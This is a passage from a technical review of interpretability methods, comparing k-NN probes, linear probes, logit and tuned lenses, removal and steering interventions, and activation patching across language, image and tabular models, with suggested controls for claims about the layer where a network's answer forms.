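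Rana looks for unreported knowledge more directly, using wrong answers. In the three larger models, 52% to 60% of wrong answers are near misses, meaning the model picks the right option when the same question is multiple choice. At the onset layer, the right answer's centroid typically ranks first or second by distance for near misses, and fourth to eighth for other errors. It ranks better for a randomly chosen near miss than for a randomly chosen other error with probability 0.75 to 0.82, counting ties as half. Ranking candidates by the model's output probabilities separates the two groups about equally well, at 0.77 to 0.82. The confidence of the model's reply separates them less well, at 0.49 to 0.66.

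### Moving a representation to another answer

All of these are readouts, and probe accuracy on its own leaves open whether the model uses what the probe finds. Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, argue that a report on a probe should separately establish that the concept is decodable, that its representations form the proposed shape, that the shape belongs to this concept and not a related one, and that the output depends on it. Rana tests the last point by taking questions that the model answered wrongly and changing their representation at one layer to

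$$h' = h + (c_{\text{right}} - c_{\text{given}}),$$

where $c_{\text{given}}$ is the centroid of the model's wrong answer and $c_{\text{right}}$ that of the correct one. The rest of the network then runs as usual. There are 121 to 233 such questions per model, and Rana tried the move at seven depths.

Before the onset, moving the representation to the right answer's centroid corrected 0% to 1% of the wrong answers. At 90% of the network's depth, it corrected 97% in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, 94% in Qwen2.5-7B and 83% in Llama-3.2-1B. A random move of the same length often changed the reply, but produced the right answer in only 2% to 4% of cases. Moving to the centroid of a randomly chosen third answer, also wrong, produced that answer in 82% to 95% of cases.

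The early moves might have failed only because they were too small. Centroids lie further apart in later layers, so the move grows from 3–5% of the representation's length at 20% of depth to 42–49% at 90%. Rana therefore compared moves of similar size on either side of the onset. Full moves of 5–8% of the length corrected 0–1% of errors at the last tested depth before the onset, while half moves of 6–8% corrected 4–16% at the first tested depth at or after it.

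In Llama-3.2-1B, Rana also enlarged the early moves. At the onset layer, a move of 17% of the typical length corrected 36% of errors. Before the onset, even a move of 44% of the typical length corrected at most 4% of errors, no more than a random move of that size. The large early moves still affected the output, changing up to 28% of the replies. The answer may reach the last position only at the onset and overwrite earlier changes there, but Rana has not tested this explanation.

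The highest success rates are the hardest to interpret because they come from late moves, which are large and close to the output. Rana notes that these moves could write the answer into the representation directly, without the model reading a centroid. A random direction is a weak control for this, since it will rarely favour any particular word. It would help to remove the answer names' output directions from the moves, as Rana did for the readout, and repeat the test. The contrast around the onset, where equally large moves start to work, is better evidence, and it shows a real effect, though one much smaller than 97%.

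The moves also require knowing the right answer, so they cannot be used to correct a model in use. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) reports that linear readouts from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B could tell three kinds of medical error apart better than chance (51.5% and 46.9%, against about 34% for a random control), but adding a fixed direction to the residual stream did not correct the errors. Rana, by contrast, chooses a different direction for each pair of answers. A representation can also reveal that an answer is wrong without revealing which answer is right.

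### Neighbourhoods in language models

Rana's jump resembles an earlier result about clusters. In *The representation landscape of few-shot learning and fine-tuning in large language models*, Doimo, Serra and colleagues (2024) gave Llama and Mistral models multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects and looked for density peaks in the last token's representation. They took the representation after the normalisation at the start of each block. In the first half of the network, the peaks corresponded to the subject of the question. With five worked examples in the prompt, the adjusted Rand index between clusters and subjects reached 0.82 in an early layer of Llama-3-8B. The number of peaks dropped sharply around layer 17 of 32, and after that, where the peaks still matched anything, they matched the letter of the answer.

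How well the late clusters match the answers depends on how the model learned the task. Fine-tuning (further training on such questions) brought the index for the answers to about 0.25 in Llama-3-8B. When the model was given worked examples instead, the index stayed below 0.05, even though accuracy was about the same. So a model can answer well without forming a separate cluster for each answer.

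Neighbourhood overlap shows a similar division between the two halves. *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models* (2023) applied this measure to transformers, including the version that counts shared labels. Doimo and colleagues used it to compare each model before and after fine-tuning. In Llama-3-8B, the share of common neighbours fell from 0.5 to about 0.3 between layers 13 and 17, close to the onset that Rana found in a newer version of the same model. Doimo and colleagues also cite a study by Emily Cheng and colleagues in which a peak in intrinsic dimension marks the change from surface features of a text to its grammar and meaning.

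Other studies compare neighbours between models. In one example from *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025), a text's ten nearest neighbours at layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B are all different from its ten at layer 30, but six of the ten at layer 30 are also among its nearest at layer 40 of Gemma-2-9B. *Global Divergence, Local Convergence* (2026) finds high overlap at matching depths even between transformers and state-space models, which process text without attention. The neighbours are therefore not specific to one training run, but these comparisons don't use labels, so they can't show when an answer forms.

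These comparisons depend heavily on which token is used. *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations* (2026) finds that, in early and middle layers, almost all of a token's nearest neighbours are other occurrences of the same word. In varied text, their share falls to between 0.2 and 0.4 by the final layers. A k-NN probe on arbitrary tokens would mostly match words. Rana avoids this problem because all prompts to a model end with the same formatting, so the last token is always the same and only its context differs.

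Zeisler, Clancy and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Quantized and Efficiently Adapted Protein Language Models*, ran true k-NN probes at every layer of transformers trained on protein sequences (strings of amino acids). They averaged each layer's output over the sequence and predicted a protein's properties, such as brightness or solubility, from its ten nearest neighbours by cosine similarity, excluding the protein itself. In nearly all models, the predictions improved with depth. The ESMC family was an exception, with early layers predicting about as well as every later layer except the last. Because these probes predict measured properties, they show at which layer a property becomes readable, not where the model's own prediction forms.

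### A tabular model that k-NN describes well

In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, Marin Biloš and colleagues compare k-NN probes with interventions in transformers that label new table rows using the labelled rows supplied with them. Figures below are averages over 49 datasets unless otherwise noted.

TabICLv2 first compresses each row into a single vector. Twelve blocks, which hold about 95% of its parameters, then let the rows exchange information. After the first of these blocks, a k-NN probe with $k = 5$ is 82.4% accurate, compared with 86.4% for the complete model. The answer appears nearly complete before most of the network has run.

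The same k-NN rule is 77.2% accurate when applied directly to the raw table's columns, so a little over half of the improvement from the raw table to the final answer has happened by the end of the first block. A nearest-centroid probe is 76.1% accurate after the first block and 85.4% after the last, where k-NN reaches 85.6%. Rows tend to have neighbours of their own class early on, but each class takes most of the twelve blocks to gather around a single centre.

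Removing any one of the twelve blocks lowers accuracy by less than 3 percentage points, which also suggests that they do little. Biloš and colleagues then made the attention uniform, so that each row took in a plain average of the labelled rows instead of drawing more on some than others. This lowered accuracy by 7 points when done in the first six blocks, 12.5 points in the last six, and 29 points in all twelve. With all twelve changed, accuracy was 57.2%, not far above the 49.8% from always guessing the most common class.

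So the model can compensate when one block is altered, but not when all of them are altered at once. If the first block had determined the answer and the rest only passed it on, uniform attention in the later blocks should have done little harm. Part of the damage may come from the averages that uniform attention produces, which the blocks still add to the residual stream. Setting the attention output to zero in all twelve blocks would separate this effect from the loss of learned attention. Either way, the output stage can't use the early class structure as easily as a k-NN probe can.

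### A tabular model that k-NN misses

TabPFNv2 shows the opposite error. A k-NN probe with $k = 5$ agrees with the model on 81% of test rows when it uses the raw table, but on only 56% when it uses the model's final features. By this measure, the model's answer appears harder to read from its final features than from its input.

The prediction instead follows the attention at layer 9, counting from 0. Let $\alpha_i^{(r)}$ be the weight that attention head $r$ gives to labelled row $i$, with $H = 6$ heads in the layer. Adding up the weights for each class gives an attention-weighted vote:

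$$\hat{p}(c) = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{r=1}^{H}\sum_i \alpha_i^{(r)}\,\mathbf{1}[y_i = c]$$

A k-NN vote has the same form, with a weight of $1/k$ for each of the $k$ nearest rows and 0 for all others, but TabPFNv2 has learned how to set the weights. The vote's probabilities have an average correlation of 0.89 with the model's own. When Biloš and colleagues made the attention at layer 9 uniform, accuracy fell from 87% to 49%, about the level of guessing the most common class.

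This shows that the model needs the attention pattern at layer 9, though the researchers describe it as only one part of a working circuit. The vote fits less well on tables with many classes, where later layers contribute more.

Distances between rows at layer 8 still explain about half of the variation in the attention weights at layer 9. A soft version of k-NN, which gives closer rows more weight and fits how quickly the weight declines, agrees with the model on 84% of rows. But a probe with equal votes and a fixed distance would give misleading prediction depths. At the last hidden layer, its predictions differ from the model's on 44% of rows, so it would place those decisions at the output, two layers after the attention that largely determines them.

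The next table compares readouts on the same models. Biloš and colleagues applied each readout to frozen representations from the layer where it worked best.

| Model | Complete model | Attention vote | 5-NN | Nearest centroid | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2 | 85.4% | 80.4% | 54.7% | 52.3% | 61.7% |
| TabICLv2 | 86.4% | 47.0% | 85.6% | 85.4% | 85.9% |
| Mitra | 86.0% | 81.5% | 78.9% | 76.9% | 77.6% |

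The full models are almost equally accurate, but the readout that works best on TabPFNv2 works worst on TabICLv2. Someone who used only k-NN probes would conclude that one model forms its answer early and the other hardly forms it at all.

The proposed readouts also help predict how the models fail. Biloš and colleagues tested two attacks aimed at these readouts on 24 of the datasets. Flipping the labels of the hubs, the 15% of labelled rows that most often appeared among other rows' neighbours, lowered the three models' performance by 2.8 to 3.7 points. Replacing every value with its rank within its column, which preserves order but not distances, lowered TabICLv2's performance by 10.1 points and TabPFNv2's by 8.0. Mitra lost only 0.4 points, because it starts by converting values to quantiles.

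### Frozen and retrained probes

Removing a block can lower a probe's accuracy either because the label is no longer readable or because it is still readable but in different coordinates. To tell these cases apart, one can compare a frozen probe, which keeps the weights it learned on the intact network, with a retrained probe, which learns new weights from the damaged network's activations.

Suppose an intact layer outputs (1, 0) for cats and (0, 1) for dogs, and removing an earlier block swaps the two numbers. The frozen probe now misclassifies every image, but the retrained one makes no errors. The label is still readable, but later layers trained on the old arrangement will confuse the two classes. For a k-NN probe, freezing means keeping the intact network's reference set, and retraining means rebuilding it with the damaged network.

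Biloš and colleagues removed the last block of the part of TabICLv2 that compresses each row and fitted linear probes to the input of the twelve main blocks.

| | Intact | Block removed |
|---|---|---|
| Complete model | 86.4% | 58.3% |
| Frozen probe | 81.2% | 55.5% |
| Retrained probe | 81.2% | 75.2% |

Most of the class information survives removal of the block, but the rest of the network can't use it. A retrained probe alone would have made the block seem almost unnecessary.

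At the last of the twelve blocks, the same removal leaves the frozen probe at 70.4% and the retrained one at 60.2%. The frozen probe is itself linear, so linear weights that reach 70.4% exist, and the retrained probe failed to find them, possibly because there were too few labelled rows. The lower figure is therefore weak evidence for the study's claim that classes are no longer linearly organised there. A retrained probe's score is a lower bound on what is readable, so it is worth checking against the frozen probe's score.

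In TabPFNv2, removing block 9 cuts the frozen probe's accuracy at that layer from 78.0% to 45.1%. The researchers also removed just the block's feed-forward part and tested retrained probes on 11 datasets, where accuracy fell by 6.3 points. For the first block, the frozen probe's accuracy falls to 40.4%, and the retrained probe's falls 48 points, from 91% to 43%. The study concludes that class information survives in this case too, in coordinates the later blocks can't use. The 43% accuracy is weak support for that, since 6 of the 11 datasets have only two classes.

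### Do harder questions use more layers?

In image classifiers, the layer at which a prediction settles varies from image to image and tends to be later for difficult ones. One might expect language models to need more layers for harder questions as well. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, looked for this by skipping layers, mainly in Llama 3.1 70B. For each layer, they measured how much skipping it changed what later layers added to the residual stream at later tokens. With $e_\ell$ for the size of this effect, their depth score is the average layer number, weighted by effect:

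$$d = \frac{\sum_\ell \ell\, e_\ell}{\sum_m e_m}$$

If four layers have equal effects, the score is 2.5. If the fourth layer's effect is three times as large as each of the others, it is 3. A model that used later layers more for hard problems would have a higher score on them.

The score did not rise with the difficulty level of mathematics problems or with the number of facts a question required the model to combine. With 20 examples per level, the test could have missed a small increase, but the models' general behaviour also suggested that there was none. Skipping a layer in the second half had little effect on later tokens. From about the middle on, applying the model's output stage directly to the residual stream gave predictions increasingly like the final ones. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the second half mostly refines the current prediction. In small models they trained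 from scratch on arithmetic, later steps of a calculation used more depth, so transformers do not always use a fixed depth.

*What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) also found little difference in effective depth between everyday reasoning, school mathematics and competition problems. Models trained to write long chains of reasoning used no more of their depth than the models they came from. Such models can do extra work by writing more tokens, each of which gets a pass through all the layers, whereas an image classifier has only one pass.

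In a more controlled experiment, Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) found some adaptation (*Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*). They gave models short family stories that ended just before a one-word answer, such as "grandson", and varied the number of relationships the model had to combine from two to ten. They read each layer with the logit lens, which applies the model's own output stage to an intermediate residual stream. In several of the larger models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy began to rise several layers earlier for short chains of relationships than for long ones. Most smaller models showed no such difference.

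They suggest that earlier studies missed the effect by defining difficulty loosely and averaging over many answer tokens. But accuracy was also higher on the short chains, and a curve that rises higher can seem to start rising earlier. Prediction depth avoids this problem because it compares the probe's prediction for each input with the model's final answer, whether or not that answer is correct.

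Fine-tuning on the stories made the adaptation clearer, but mainly when it changed all the weights, which also destroyed the models' general language ability. Curth and colleagues think that models trained for general language modelling may reserve some layers for other work, such as assembling words from tokens. *Skip a Layer or Loop It?* (2026) found that harder inputs benefited from running more layers when layers could be repeated. This doesn't show that models use more of their layers for harder inputs in an ordinary pass.

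The image and language results measure different things. Prediction depth measures when an input's neighbours agree with the final answer, while the depth score measures which layers affect later computation. A mislabelled photograph is also difficult in a different way from a problem with many steps. The language result closest to prediction depth comes from Kim and colleagues, who, as Rana notes, found that correct and incorrect predictions follow similar confidence curves across the layers. In image classifiers, by contrast, predictions that settle early are more often correct.

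Rana's questions would allow a closer comparison. Their subjects range from famous to obscure, in three bands based on how many language editions of Wikipedia have an article on them. For each question, one could find the layer from which the nearest centroid always matches the model's answer, then compare the bands. If answers about obscure people settled later, language models would resemble image classifiers in this respect. If answers in all three bands settled at the same layer, the onset would more likely be a fixed stage of processing.

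## What a readout depth can and cannot establish

If every probe from layer 5 on agrees with a network's final prediction, concluding that the network made its decision at layer 5 still requires three assumptions, each of which can be false: that the early agreement reflects the network's own computation, that the later layers add nothing the answer depends on, and that the probes before layer 5 failed because there was no answer to find.

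### From agreement to a decision

Inputs with a depth of 0 are the clearest counterexample. Their nearest neighbours in the raw pixels already have the label that the network will return, because the images resemble others with that label. Baldock and colleagues note that this holds for the large majority of Fashion-MNIST images. No layer has computed anything at that point, so the network can't have decided.

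Similarity between inputs can produce early agreement in hidden layers too. Suppose most photographs of ships in the reference set show blue water. A probe at layer 1 might return "ship" for a new photograph because of its colour, while the network's prediction depends on the hull, which it detects at layer 6, and not on colour. Both output "ship", so the depth is 1 or lower. One could test this by turning the water grey. If the early readouts change and the final prediction doesn't, the early agreement came from colour.

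Imbalanced reference labels can also make a probe agree with the network's output. If 90% of the stored examples are dogs, and a layer's activations are unrelated to the class, a vote among 30 neighbours still returns "dog" almost every time. If every hidden layer were like this, inputs that the network classifies as dogs would get a depth of 0.

Even when the early readout does reflect the network's computation, later layers may have to carry the answer to the output, strengthen it or protect it from other signals. Here is an invented residual network in which each block adds to the lead of "cat" over "dog":

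| After block | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the lead | – | 0 | −1.5 | +1.5 | −1.0 |
| Lead of "cat" | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

The lead stays positive, so a readout based on it returns "cat" from block 5 on. But if block 8 were removed and the other blocks added the same amounts as before, the lead would end at −0.5 and the network would answer "dog". The answer therefore depends on block 8 even though the readout depth is 5. The attention ablations in TabICLv2 showed a similar dependence in a real model.

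Baldock and colleagues "expressly do not claim" that a network needs only a lower prediction depth to be accurate, and they would not expect a network with frozen later layers to generalise well.

A late or failed readout is also hard to interpret, because the distance metric may be wrong for that layer. Tripling one unit's activation can delay a k-NN readout without changing any output. In TabPFNv2, the k-NN probes disagreed with the model on many rows even at the last hidden layer.

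### Information that a network holds but does not need

Critics of probing in language research have raised the same problem for trained probes. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) say that work from 2016 to 2019 produced a rich catalogue of information present in activations, but stress that what its presence implies still needs careful thought.

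Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether a probe could detect information that was useless for a network's task. They trained one set of networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentence pairs in the past tense, so tense could not help. They then trained a probe to tell past from present tense using the networks' sentence representations. Guessing would give 50% accuracy, but for one type of network the probe reached 82.8%, compared with 82.9% for networks trained on equally many pairs of mixed tense.

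Much of this information came from the networks' input word vectors, which were pretrained on large amounts of text. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random word vectors instead, using the full training data, the probe's accuracy for the same type of network fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. In experiments with artificial data, probes detected a property in the networks with accuracy well above chance, even when the property was random noise with respect to the task.

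A k-NN probe for the network's own answer is easier to justify than a probe for tense, because the network must represent its answer by the output layer. The criticism still applies to earlier layers, where the probe may predict the answer from information the network doesn't use to produce it.

Removal tests address use directly. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, studied BERT, a language model that predicts words from the text on both sides. They train a linear classifier to read a property, such as part of speech, and then delete the direction it relies on. For a single direction $w$, the new representation is

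$$h' = h - \frac{w \cdot h}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w.$$

They repeat this with new classifiers until none does noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. Then they have the model predict words from what is left. As a control, they delete the same number of random directions.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Word prediction, intact | Property removed | Random directions removed |
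|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Named entities | 93.5% | 86.1% | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Part of speech | 92.3% | 31.8% | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |

The start of a phrase is easy to read from BERT's last layer, but removing this information doesn't reduce the model's word-prediction accuracy. Removing part of speech lowers it by 32 points. When a property occupies many directions, it is essential to compare its removal with the removal of the same number of random directions. Removing grammatical relations took out 738 of BERT's 768 directions and reduced accuracy to 7.1%, but removing 738 random directions reduced it to 12.3%.

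BERT's accuracy is so high in these figures because the text included the word it had to predict. When Elazar and colleagues hid that word, removing information about phrase starts lowered accuracy by 0.8 points, compared with 0.3 for removing random directions. They suggest that the model may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers. If so, the last layer still holds information that the model no longer uses.

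They also removed properties from one layer at a time. With the word hidden, removing part of speech did the most damage around layer 3 and at layer 12, yet probes could read it accurately only towards the last layers. With the word visible, probes could read it with over 80% accuracy at every layer, but removing it did the most damage at layer 11, where performance fell by 41 points. So a property can be easiest to read well before or well after a layer where the model depends on it.

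The method misses any information that linear classifiers don't find, so one should rerun the k-NN probe after the removal in case it can still read the property. The method also deletes anything that happens to vary with the property, and damage at layer 3 has more layers in which to grow than damage at a later layer. However, a 2018 study by Mario Giulianelli and colleagues, described by Belinkov, suggests that a language model does use what a probe reads. Using the probe's gradients to adjust the model's activations made the model better at matching verbs to singular and plural subjects.

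### Control tasks and the choice of probe

A probe may also succeed because it has learned the task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measure this by giving the probe a meaningless task of the same form. For part of speech, they assign each distinct word one of the 45 tags at random, the same tag wherever the word occurs. A probe can learn this only by memorising words. They define selectivity as

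$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

On the first layer of ELMo, an earlier language model, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of only 4.5. The second probe's accuracy is weak evidence of how ELMo represents parts of speech, because that probe could learn almost any tagging.

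The choice of measure can change which layer looks best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify in the first layer, which would help a probe on both tasks.

Tiago Pimentel and colleagues argue instead, in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), that one should use the most complex probe available to estimate how much information a representation contains, because a weaker one underestimates it. They compare the information before and after applying a control function to the representation, such as one that removes a word's context. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) finds the two kinds of control equivalent as long as the control is random.

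An ideal probe, however, would be useless for locating a decision, because it could work out the network's answer from the input alone and every depth would be 0. A probe gives a depth above 0 only because it has limits, so the meaning of that depth depends on those limits.

A k-NN probe fits no weights, so it seems to avoid the argument over probe complexity. Belinkov recommends parameter-free probes where possible because they do not have some of the problems of trained ones. A vote among 30 neighbours mostly can't reproduce random labels that a linear probe on a wide layer can fit.

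But a k-NN probe can still memorise groups. Suppose we divide the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 at random into two sets of 50 and use the probe to predict which set an image belongs to. Once images cluster by class, the probe will do very well even though the network has never learned the division, because the probe's reference set contains the information that a linear probe would store in its weights. A k-NN probe would also do well on Hewitt and Liang's control task in an early layer where a word's neighbours are mostly other occurrences of that word.

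A method that needs no training still involves choices, and these can matter more than fitting. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) score answers to multiple-choice science questions with a single direction, computed by averaging over 50 examples. With the Gemma-2-2B model, the average step from no answer to the right answer picks the right option 27.6% of the time, while the average step from the wrong answers to the right one, at the same layer, does so 66.5% of the time. Logistic regression fitted to the same examples came within 2.1 points of the better direction, so the choice of comparison made far more difference than training a classifier.

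A k-NN probe requires choosing $k$, the distance, the placement and the reference set. Four values of $k$, three distances and two placements already give 24 stacks of probes. Suppose their average depths varied independently around the same value with a standard deviation of half a layer. Reporting only the earliest of the 24 would then give a depth about one layer too early, purely because of how that stack was selected.

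### Problem difficulty in a reasoning model

*Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (Ishraq, Nahid and colleagues, November 2026) shows how a property can be readable throughout a model without any sign that the model uses it. The researchers measured the difficulty of 497 olympiad problems by the logarithm of the number of tokens Qwen3.5-4B wrote when solving them. They then fitted linear probes to predict this logarithm from the model's activations on the problem text, before it had written anything.

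Difficulty was readable at every layer. The rank correlation between predicted and measured difficulty on held-out problems was 0.69 in the first tenth of the network and 0.78 between half and three quarters of the way through. Predictions from the words of the problem alone reached 0.60, so much of the readout may come from wording.

To test whether the model uses the information, Ishraq and colleagues shifted the layer 15 activations by two standard deviations along the probe's direction at every token of the problem. They did this for 60 problems, with two solutions per condition. Changes in token count are in natural logarithms, so +0.19 means about 20% more tokens. Brackets show 95% intervals.

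| Push at layer 15 | Change in the probes' readings at later layers | Change in reasoning length |
|---|---|---|
| Towards "harder" | +0.187 | −0.003 (−0.114 to +0.111) |
| Towards "easier" | −0.186 | −0.004 (−0.122 to +0.113) |
| Random direction | +0.012 | +0.062 (−0.047 to +0.167) |

The later layers passed the change on, and the probes there detected it, but the model's reasoning became neither longer nor shorter. If the reasoning length had followed the probes' readings, solutions would have been 30% to 45% longer after the push towards "harder" than after the push towards "easier". The measured difference was 0.1%, with an interval from 9% shorter to 12% longer.

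This rules out a full effect of that push, but it does not show that the model ignores difficulty. Ishraq and colleagues tested only one direction, at one layer and one strength in one model, though their probe draws on some 20 to 50 directions. They also cite Sheng and colleagues (2025), who did change reasoning length by pushing along a direction of their own.

The direction may have been a poor choice for a push. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) explains that a linear probe's weights need not point the way the classes differ. If $\Delta\mu$ is the difference between two class averages and $\Sigma_W$ the covariance within the classes, the best linear weights are

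$$w = \Sigma_W^{-1}\,\Delta\mu.$$

Suppose two classes differ by 1 in the first activation and not at all in the second, and the noise in the two activations has variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9. Then $w$ is proportional to (1, −0.9). Subtracting the second activation cancels noise, which helps the probe read the class. But adding $w$ to a representation lowers the second activation almost as much as it raises the first, which moves the representation into a region where examples of either class are rare. Rana's moves between centroids avoid this problem because they follow $\Delta\mu$.

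*Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) found that confining probes to directions with a strong effect on the model made pushes along them work much better, while the probes' median accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%. But a better direction doesn't always help. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tried seven ways of choosing a direction, including the difference between class averages. The interventions ran correctly and changed the outputs, but not in the intended way. The evaluations were small.

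Adding information and removing it can also lead to different conclusions about whether a model uses it. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, the study of medical errors described earlier, found that pushing along a fixed direction did not correct the errors, but erasing the readable information lowered performance by 3.6 points. The model's performance seems to depend on something in those directions, even though adding more of it doesn't help. A failed push is therefore weaker evidence that a model doesn't use the information than a removal that does no harm.

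### Other ways to locate an answer

Researchers have several other methods for assigning a layer to a network's answer. These methods measure different things, so they can give different layers for the same answer without any of them being wrong.

| Method | What its layer number means | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| k-NN probe | Most neighbours carry the answer's label from here on | Distance reflects what matters to the network |
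| Logit lens | The model's own output stage gives the answer from here on | Inner layers use the same coordinates as the last |
| Tuned lens | The output stage gives the answer after a fitted translation | The translation doesn't work out the answer itself |
| Early exit | An added classifier can return the answer here | This classifier can stand in for the skipped layers |
| Activation patching | Copying activations here from another run also transfers its answer | The copied activations fit the new run |

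The logit lens and the tuned lens both read a language model's inner states through its output vocabulary. The tuned lens also adds a separate affine map for each layer, as *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) describes. If a middle layer represents the answer in rotated coordinates and later layers rotate it back, the tuned lens can find the answer earlier than the logit lens. Both lenses suit the residual stream because its width is the same at every layer. In a VGG16, the output layer takes 512 activations and can't read the 65,536 from the first convolution, but a k-NN probe works at any width.

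Early exits save computation by letting easy inputs leave the network early. Baldock and colleagues cite them as a sign that easier examples need less computation. An accurate exit at layer 5 shows that five layers and a classifier are enough for those inputs. But the original network has no exit there, and its answer may still depend on what layers 6 and later do. Training the exits together with the network also changes the layers being studied.

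Activation patching is the only method in the table that intervenes on the model. One runs the model on two inputs, copies an activation from the first run into the second, and lets the second run continue. If the model now gives the first input's answer, the copied activation was enough to determine it. The amount copied matters. In a plain chain such as VGG16, copying the entire output of any layer, or even the input pixels, always transfers the answer, because the later layers receive nothing else. Copying whole layers in such a network therefore can't show where the decision forms.

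Patching becomes informative when one copies only part of the state, such as the last token's residual stream in a transformer. Suppose a k-NN probe can read the answer at the last token from layer 5 onward, but copying that token's state into a run on a second input transfers the answer only from layer 7 onward. The answer is then readable at layer 5 but not yet settled, probably because attention in layers 6 and 7 brings in the second input's own answer from other tokens and overwrites the copy.

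Patching needs controls as well. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which states from a model's written reasoning will work as patches. States from earlier in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could succeed by detecting position alone. As a control, the paper also trains probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. The probes trained on the real labels did better in all 50 cases in the main comparison, so they detect more than position.

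### Controls for a claim about location

| Control | Error it catches |
|---|---|
| The same probes on an untrained network | Crediting training with structure that the architecture passes on from the input |
| Shuffled reference labels | Agreement that comes from class frequencies or from groups unrelated to the answer |
| A baseline that uses only the input | Agreement that comes from inputs that look or read alike |
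| Several values of $k$ and several distances | A depth that reflects the scale of the activations or the size of the vote |
| Probes on both sides of each activation function | A depth that holds only on the upper or lower envelope |
| Several random seeds | A depth peculiar to one training run |
| An intervention at the claimed layer and before it | Readable information that the network does not use, or uses elsewhere |

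An untrained network's answers are arbitrary, so one should compare its readouts with the trained network's final predictions. An untrained network also differs from the trained one in many ways at once. To separate such differences, *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi, 2026) gives random layers one property of the trained weights at a time and measures how well a decoder can reconstruct a layer's input from its output. Copying the directions of the trained weights (their singular vectors) tended to make reconstruction easier, while copying their strengths (the singular values) made it harder. For k-NN probes, one could similarly give an untrained network the trained network's channel scales to see how much of a change in depth comes from scale alone.

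Shuffling labels over the whole reference set preserves only the class frequencies, so any early depths that remain come from frequency. Assigning random labels to whole groups instead, as with the random halves of CIFAR-100, detects memorised groups. The input-only baseline is the probe on the pixels for images, and can be word counts or length for text.

One should choose $k$, the distance and the rule for selecting a layer before looking at the results, or choose them on separate data. Otherwise the reported accuracy can be too high. In an example from Ishraq and colleagues, a published baseline for their competition reported 58.4% accuracy from probes, but the probes averaged 50.1% over all layers, and selecting the layer on separate data lowered the 58.4% to 55.2%.

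Suppose the probes place the answer at layer 8. The intervention would move representations from their own class's centroid towards another's at layers 4, 6 and 8, by the same fraction of their length each time, with random moves of the same size for comparison. If the network settles on the answer at layer 8, its output should shift towards the other class when representations are moved there, but not at layers 4 and 6. If the output already shifts at layer 6, the network uses the class information before the probes can read it, and their estimate of the depth is too late. If the output shifts at none of these layers, the class information at layer 8 should be removed before drawing a conclusion, because removing it can impair the output even when moving the representations has no effect.
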